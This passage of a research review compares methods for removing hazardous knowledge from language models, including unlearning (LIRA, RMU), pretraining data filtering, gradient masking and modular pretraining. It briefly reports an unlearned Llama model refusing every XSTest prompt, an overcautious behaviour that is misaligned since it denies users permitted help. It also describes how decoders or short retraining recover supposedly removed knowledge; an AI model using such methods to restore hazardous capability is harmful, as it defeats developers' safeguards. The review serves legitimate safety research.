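| WMDP cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| | RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| TOFU, Gemma 2 9B | LIRA | −19.8 | +5.3 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
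| | RMU | −21.6 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| | Gradient difference | −1.3 | +29.8 | +4.6 | +0.9 |

Forget-set accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly, so it measures whether the model can still recognise the right answer. Cross-entropy on the forget answers measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer. Cross-entropy on the retained answers does the same for harmless knowledge close to the forget set, which is general computing in the WMDP test and the other 180 authors in TOFU. Easley and Farquhar prefer this to MMLU for measuring damage because nearby knowledge is at the greatest risk. By this measure, neither LIRA nor RMU did measurable harm.

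Gradient difference shows why both forget-set measures are necessary. On Gemma, it made each token of the correct cybersecurity answers more than 10¹⁵ times less probable on average. But it suppressed the wording without removing the knowledge, since the model still picked the right option almost as often as before.

The results for LIRA and RMU are closer. RMU lowered accuracy more on Gemma and less on Llama, while LIRA raised the cross-entropy more on both. Easley and Farquhar count the larger rise in LIRA's favour and add that RMU's answers often contained nonsense, such as strings of the word "of". Accuracy is harder to compare because the methods had different stopping rules. LIRA's cybersecurity runs on Gemma stopped once accuracy fell below 38%, whereas the limit for the other two methods was a cross-entropy of 3 on retained answers, the point at which the output stops being fully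 coherent. LIRA's final accuracy of about 37% therefore partly reflects its stopping rule. The scores also fluctuate during training, so a run that stops at the first low score will tend to look slightly better than it is.

A model with higher cross-entropy isn't necessarily closer to ignorance. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the probabilities that a Llama 2 model retrained without some of TOFU's authors gave to the true answers about them. These varied widely between questions because the other training data explain some answers better than others. An ignorant model can also still predict ordinary English. Asked for the boiling point of water in La Paz, it would give fairly high probability to most of "Water boils at about 88 °C there" and low probability mainly to the number.

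LIRA's cross-entropy rise of 5.4 on Gemma means that the average token of a true answer became about 220 times less probable, compared with about five times for RMU. On Llama, LIRA's rise of 10.5 made the average token about 36,000 times less probable. A model that gave all of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would have a cross-entropy of 11.8, so this rise takes the unlearned model most of the way to that level. A model that had simply never been trained on hacking would probably not give plain English answers such low probabilities. On this measure, RMU may be closer to such a model, even though the text it generates is worse.

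Lu and colleagues also use a frozen classifier for unlearning, but theirs scores the model's responses instead of its representation of the question. It estimates whose data a response came from, and reinforcement learning then lowers the estimate for the data to be forgotten. In one example, the question is which of an invented novelist's books most clearly shows the influence of his father, a radiologist. The classifier gave the original model's true answer 0.9998. It gave 0.0061 to the retrained model's invented title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and 0.2824 to a damaged model that repeated the word "keen". Lower scores are better, so the classifier rated the ignorant answer above gibberish here, although nobody had written an ignorant answer to train it on. The method requires the developer to know who supplied each part of the training data.

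### The right score on the cybersecurity test

Without a retrained model, Easley and Farquhar estimated what an ideally unlearned Gemma should score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Their figure of about 30% combines guessing on the 108 dangerous questions in their sample with Gemma's original accuracy of 58% on the 20 harmless ones:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 = (27 + 11.6) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

They call the 58% a conservative assumption because the harmless questions tend to be basic. Gemma correctly answered all three examples they print. If it could answer every harmless question, the right score would be (27 + 20) ÷ 128, or about 37%, which is what LIRA scored.

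The target is therefore a range from about 30% to 37%, and both LIRA (37%) and RMU (34%) fall within it. RMU's lower score does not prove that it unlearned more effectively, since some of the additional wrong answers may be to questions about ordinary commands. The range is also uncertain. With a sample of 128, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would move the lower end by two or three points and the upper end by about five. The estimate also assumes that a model without the hazardous knowledge would do no better than chance on the dangerous questions.

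This substitute for a retrained model's score takes little compute, but it is only one number and doesn't show how the ideal model would answer any particular question.

### Removed or only unexpressed

Easley and Farquhar say that LIRA may only make knowledge inexpressible rather than remove it, and that it doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards. The design makes it likely that the knowledge stays in the model. In the cybersecurity runs on Gemma, training left layers 25 to 41 unchanged, so any facts stored there remained. Training changed the representations that reach those layers, which might otherwise have retrieved the facts.

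Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for knowledge of this kind in models unlearned by other methods. They attached a small decoder to each layer, trained it to write the answers to 80% of the forget-set questions from that layer's representations, and tested it on the other 20%. For example, when asked the year of an event from a news article, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder attached to one of its late layers gave the correct year, 2005.

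They also tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, rewritten without answer options. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods they compared (31.2%, against 42.5% for NPO), yet the decoders recovered substantially more from the RMU model than from the NPO model. The simple classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on RMU's representations did little better than chance, so they evidently failed to detect some of the remaining knowledge.

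The decoders may exaggerate the problem in TOFU. The training and test questions are about the same 20 authors, so a decoder could learn something about an author from one question and use it on another. Applying the same procedure to a model never trained on text about these authors would show how much this adds to the measured problem.

Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test LIRA, but its design determines part of the result. LIRA leaves the layers before layer 9 unchanged in the cybersecurity runs, so a decoder attached there would recover as much as it could from the original model. Their own method, PARS, trains a model against such decoders at several layers. This resembles LIRA's cycle, except that the decoder's task is to reproduce the forgotten text, not just to recognise its subject. On TOFU, PARS reduced the rate of correct answers about the forgotten authors from 26.7% to 13.0%,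 but a short round of retraining on some of the forgotten material raised it to 20.4%, the same as for NPO.

### From cybersecurity to biology

Easley and Farquhar introduce the classifier with the example of bioweapon knowledge, but their unlearning experiments cover only cybersecurity and TOFU's invented authors. They expected LIRA to struggle with an arbitrary boundary like TOFU's, but it lowered Gemma's accuracy there nearly as much as RMU did. Such a boundary may therefore be less of an obstacle than they expected, at least when unique names mark it.

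The distinction between hazardous and harmless biology is meaningful but blurred. Hazardous virology uses the same concepts as ordinary virology, whereas offensive hacking is fairly easy to tell apart from general computing. A classifier might therefore recognise virology as a whole, and training against that classifier could reproduce RMU's losses in the subject. To prevent this, the retain set would have to include many harmless virology questions.

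The nearest test on biology comes from a related method, PRISM. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) train a classifier to separate harmful from harmless items by their representations, then train the model until the classifier labels the forget-set items harmless. Unlike LIRA, PRISM keeps the classifier fixed during unlearning and adds a loss based on NPO. On a combined measure of forgetting WMDP biology and keeping general abilities, which runs from 0 to 1, PRISM scored 0.521 on Llama 2 7B, where the next best method scored 0.519, and 0.761 on an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the next best scored 0.721.

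These scores are weak evidence that a classifier can replace ignorant answers in biology. The forget set included paraphrases of WMDP's own questions, so the model trained on questions close to the test's. Yan and colleagues also built part of the retain set by putting WMDP questions to a model that had already undergone unlearning and checking its replies by hand, so they still needed another model's answers as examples of harmless responses, even with a classifier to mark the hazardous questions. The resulting Llama model also refused every prompt in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, up from 87.8% before unlearning.

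## Models trained without the hazardous material

If a developer keeps hazardous text out of the training data, the resulting model answers questions on the subject as a model never trained on that text would, so nobody has to write, estimate or imitate those answers. TOFU's retrained model provides the same thing for invented authors, but it only requires repeating a short round of fine-tuning. For biology, the developer has to leave the text out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large part of the web.

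### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and more questions and answers.

Their filter has two stages:

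1. A program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms. A language model extracted these terms from papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and the researchers kept only terms that occur there often enough compared with general biology papers. About 92% of the web documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that resemble the hazardous papers. It learned from nearly 200,000 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, articles and exams, because web pages rarely look like journal articles.

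Filtering all the data with both stages added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Most of the saving comes from the first stage, which only searches for words.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of the filter. The strong version removes everything the word search flags, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the final mixture. The weak version treats the web documents the same way, but in the final mixture it keeps flagged documents that the classifier classifies as harmless, so it removes only 5.0% of that mixture.

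### Keeping models from guessing

WMDP's biology questions are easier to guess than the 25% chance rate suggests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, they scored between 50% and 55%.

The researchers therefore set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly in this way, which left 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the options. The model gives a probability to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and the most probable counts as its choice. This version has 1,076 questions, because some questions make no sense without their options.

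The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All WMDP biology | Guessable questions | Other questions | Options not shown | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When they aren't shown the answer options, the filtered models do about as well as random guessing. Their general knowledge is almost intact. The average score on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed examples of multiple-choice biology questions. To check this, the researchers trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the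 less guessable questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

The effect of filtering on ordinary virology knowledge is less clear. To test harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP. RMU did the most damage in virology, and a filter that removes documents about vaccines would probably do some there too.

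The first column estimates what a model trained without the hazardous papers should score on WMDP biology, which the unlearning experiments lacked. The estimate is about 40%, well above chance. RMU and ELM brought Zephyr-7B down to about 30%, and their developers treated scores closer to 25% as better. If Zephyr without the papers would also have scored about 40%, both methods lowered its score too far, much as a chance-level score would be too low on TOFU's guessable questions. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a stronger model than these and might guess better, and because the filtered models may have learned some hazardous facts from documents that the filter missed. But their scores without options suggest that they learned few.

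The same doubt applies to one of the paper's comparisons. Applying circuit breakers to the unfiltered model produced lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, and O'Brien and colleagues count this as better performance. A score below that of a model never trained on the material could equally mean that the method impaired the model's general ability to answer biology questions.

The researchers released their models and suggest using them to study unlearning. An unfiltered model and its filtered twin have the same design and vocabulary, so one can compare an unlearned model's probabilities with those of a model that never learned the material. This makes it possible to calculate forget quality for biology, which was previously impossible, though only for models of this size. However, these models were not trained as chatbots, so their replies are weak evidence of whether an ignorant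 chatbot would admit ignorance or make something up.

Filtering also proved more than ten times as durable as later unlearning when the researchers trained the finished models further.

### Facts in the prompt and false facts in the data

A model trained without hazardous material can still use that material when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one. Models treated with circuit breakers did badly even with the abstract.

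A model trained without the hazardous material can still answer questions from a hazardous text it is given, just as a person who has never studied virology can find an answer in a paragraph about it. Circuit breakers interfere with how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. A model that can't use hazardous text may be safer, and O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breakers gave better protection than either alone. But a developer who wants to imitate an ignorant model should not aim for an inability to use such text. The researchers also see a use for the filtered model's behaviour, since a company could let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge.

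In addition to withholding the hazardous material, the researchers then tried teaching the model falsehoods about it during the last stage of pretraining. They had a language model rewrite the forget-set papers in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but was meant to remain plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with scrambled high-school cell biology, so a passage about anthrax might describe the bacterium in terms of chloroplasts and telomeres.

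Neither version improved clearly on filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. False statements can't teach true facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the language of biology and therefore better at guessing. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced no coherent set of false beliefs. Ye and colleagues found a similar problem when they taught models inconsistent false biographies after pretraining. Leaving the text out was therefore cheaper than writing thousands of substitute documents and at least as effective.

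Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't state the facts, whereas rudeness or a willingness to comply doesn't depend on any particular document. This would fit the difference between refusing and not knowing.

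### Reserving parameters for biology

A model still learns from any hazardous text that a filter misses. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) propose Selective Gradient Masking, which tolerates such mistakes better. It trains the model on the hazardous text, directs what the model learns from it into a few chosen parameters, and then deletes those parameters. The method is a version of gradient routing, an earlier technique that controls which parts of a model learn from which data.

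The developer first reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training data into three groups. Each group gets different treatment:

- For text labelled as unwanted, the developer calculates the changes to all parameters as usual, but applies them only to the reserved ones.
- For text labelled as harmless, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero while the model processes it, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
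- For text without a confident label, training proceeds normally and can change every parameter.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. No step requires a target answer, because the model learns to predict the real text throughout.

The method tolerates errors because of the third group. Once the reserved parameters have started to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology text mostly changes those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption. To test it, they tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, using children's stories in English and Spanish for which they knew every correct label.

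In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The unlabelled text therefore had the effect that less than 1% of it would have had in ordinary training. A filter with the same error rate would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these are tiny by current standards.

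### Two filters, two ignorant models

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They used the topic labels that Wikipedia's own classifier gives to articles. A weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, about 4% of the text. A strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because articles on these subjects often contain biology. (These are not the same as the weak and strong filters in *Deep Ignorance*.)

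The model was too small for WMDP, so the researchers measured how well it predicted unseen articles and expressed the result as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that the model predicts the articles only as well as an ordinary model given 5% of the training. A negative penalty means that it predicts them better than an ordinary model given the full training.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General subjects (%) |
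|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Filtering improved results on general subjects because every model had the same amount of training, so the filtered models spent more of it on the remaining material. Selective Gradient Masking made general learning slightly less efficient, but it removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to absorption, since the method can remove some of the biology in a medical article and leave the medicine. Alternatively, deleting parameters may damage the model's grasp of biology more than ignorance alone would. The researchers checked that a few extreme errors didn't account for the high figure, but this can't fully separate damage from ignorance.

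The two filters also produce different versions of "the model that never learned biology". Both filtered models are almost equally ignorant of biology, at 95% and 96%, but they differ enormously in medicine, chemistry and environmental science. If a user asks why a patient with kidney disease becomes anaemic, the first model may explain it correctly because it was trained on the medical articles, while the second probably can't. Either response could count as the ignorant answer, since both models were trained without the biology articles.

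Averaging over repeated training runs would deal with the random variation that Bogen and colleagues described, but not with this difference, which comes from a decision about which texts count as biology. What the ignorant model would say depends on that decision, so the developer has to make it first.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in *Deep Ignorance*. Its two filters target the same hazardous papers, but the resulting models scored 49.1% and 56.8% on the guessable questions. The rescued documents may have helped the second model guess, even though they contained little that the classifier flagged as hazardous.

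### Several ignorant models from one training run

A developer might want several models that each lack different hazardous knowledge. A hospital could use a model with knowledge of virology but not hacking, and a security company the reverse. With filtering, each combination requires its own pretraining run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) get all the combinations from one run with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

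GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module both process it. Training always changes the module but changes the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training on general text occasionally switches on a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without active modules. After training, the developer switches modules on or off for each user.

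The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. The researchers compared five settings, one with no module and one for each of the four modules alone, with five models trained separately on filtered data.

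The compute ratio, which is one minus the compute penalty, measures performance. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as a model trained on everything. In this experiment, GRAM scored roughly the same as filtering on general text, permitted subjects and restricted subjects, while needing a fifth of the training. In a preliminary test on children's stories, with story topics as the restricted subjects, GRAM averaged 0.95 on permitted topics and filtering averaged 0.96. On general stories, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering scored 0.96.

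A simpler method, in which the developer trains one model on filtered data and then a small add-on for each restricted subject, did about as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when the researchers switched on all four subjects together, because its modules kept working while the add-ons interfered with one another. Since GRAM's four modules work in any combination, a single training run can provide 16 different models.

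GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. When only half of the data had labels, the filtered models reached a ratio of 0.85 on the restricted subjects, because they had learned most of the restricted material from the unlabelled half of the text. GRAM reached 0.60. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains this too, though they haven't tested that directly.

Even with perfect labels, the ratio for a subject the model has never seen can be far above zero. In the children's stories, a filtered model scored 0.65 on one of the missing topics. A model that can read English will predict much of a story even when the topic is unfamiliar. Roland and colleagues define the ideal score on restricted subjects as 0, but an unlearned model that scored 0 would be further from the filtered model than one that scored 0.65. The filters lowered performance much more on biology articles, probably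 because these contain far more specialised language.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model, and said that it would publish the model's parameters for anyone to download by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The company also trained a version that kept this material and gave both versions an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the version that kept the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

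The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Filtering had a larger effect in *Deep Ignorance*, where it brought scores on one version of the biology test down to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned, because it is a "post-trained version of Kimi K3", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed security data from two later stages, mid-training and reinforcement learning, and kept the general coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro thus received less additional practice in hacking, but the original pretraining may have taught it a good deal about the subject.

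The tests also measure different things. The biology questions mostly test knowledge of facts. In Moonshot's test, as Maier describes it, the model receives a program's source code and a short hint, so it already has much of the information it needs. General skill at reading and writing code would help even a model with no training on security material. The filtered biology models also did well when given the relevant abstract.

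### What an ignorant model can work out

A filtered model meets the classical standard for unlearning by definition, but it may still infer what the developer removed, as in the La Paz example. The experiments give only partial evidence about how often this happens with hazardous subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models couldn't recover the missing facts from general biology when they weren't shown the answer options. With the options, they scored about 34% on the less guessable questions, nine points above chance. They may have used ordinary biology to rule out wrong answers, but clues left in the questions' wording, or documents the filter missed, would also raise the score. The models are also weak, and a model that struggles with college biology is unlikely to derive much from it. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology,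 while the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 72%.

Roland and colleagues trained filtered and ordinary models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. As the models got larger, the gap between the two kinds grew on the restricted subjects and stayed small on the permitted ones. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models can replace the missing text by reasoning from the rest, since that should have made the gap shrink. The researchers suggest that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general features of language, which any text can teach, while a larger model's progress depends more on facts specific to the subject.

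This is encouraging for filtering, but predicting the next word of a virology paper is different from solving a problem in virology. A model might fail to predict a result and still reach it after several pages of reasoning. None of these experiments let the filtered models reason at such length, and the largest model had fewer than 7 billion parameters, compared with nearly 3 trillion for Kimi K3.

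Kimi K3.1 Pro is large enough, but its 81% result doesn't show whether it relied on inference from permitted knowledge. It may have done so by applying general programming ability to an unfamiliar problem, but the result may instead come from knowledge left over from Kimi K3 or from security material that the company failed to remove. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to pretrain a model of that size without the security material and give it the same test.

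Even then, the result might not apply to biology. A good programmer can find a flaw by studying the code, which contains everything needed to find it. Many biological facts come from experiments whose results can't be deduced from a textbook. Hacking may therefore be easier to reconstruct than virology, though this is a conjecture that these studies didn't test.

### The boundary that remains

When filtering data, the developer has to decide which texts to train the model on, rather than how it should answer each hazardous question. This is more manageable because people can judge an existing document, whereas no one has seen how a model without the hazardous knowledge would answer. Developers can also label a sample of documents and train a classifier to label the rest.

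Deciding what to remove is still hard, and these studies largely avoid the decision. O'Brien and colleagues write that they don't confront the problem of defining acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and use WMDP as their target instead. Their classifier gives every document a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which documents are removed. A cutoff of 0.5 removed 2.0% of the documents in the final training mixture, while the cutoff of about 0.01 used for their main models removed 5.0%. The classifier doesn't determine which cutoff is right, and each one produces a model with different gaps in its knowledge.

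Sorting by document is also crude, because a medical article may contain one paragraph of hazardous detail, and a filter must keep or remove the whole article. Selective Gradient Masking and GRAM reduce the harm from sorting mistakes, but they still need enough correct labels to direct hazardous knowledge into the reserved parameters. Roland and colleagues add that when a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one, a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

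GRAM does make a disputed boundary less of a problem. If ordinary virology is wrongly classed as hazardous, a developer can switch the module on for a medical school and leave it off for the public. The student in Wybitul's example, whose question about antibodies is the same as an attacker's, could then get an answer by verifying their identity. With Selective Gradient Masking, a developer could keep the model from before the deletion for the same purpose. In the method's standard form, though, that model had learned biology poorly, with a compute penalty of 85%. Shilov and colleagues lowered the penalty to 30% by loosening the separation, but this also left more biology in the model after the deletion.

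The main drawback of all these methods is that the developer has to act during pretraining, so they can't help with a model that has already finished it. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 specialised processors, and a computing contract worth $476,000 covered the project's pretraining runs. Those models are small, and a leading commercial model costs far more. It is also unknown whether the separation in GRAM would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

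Filtering also requires developers to define the hazard before pretraining, although Barez and colleagues expect the definition to need several revisions. Each time a revision adds a new subject, a developer who filters has to pretrain the model again, whereas one who uses RMU only has to change the forget set and repeat a short round of training.
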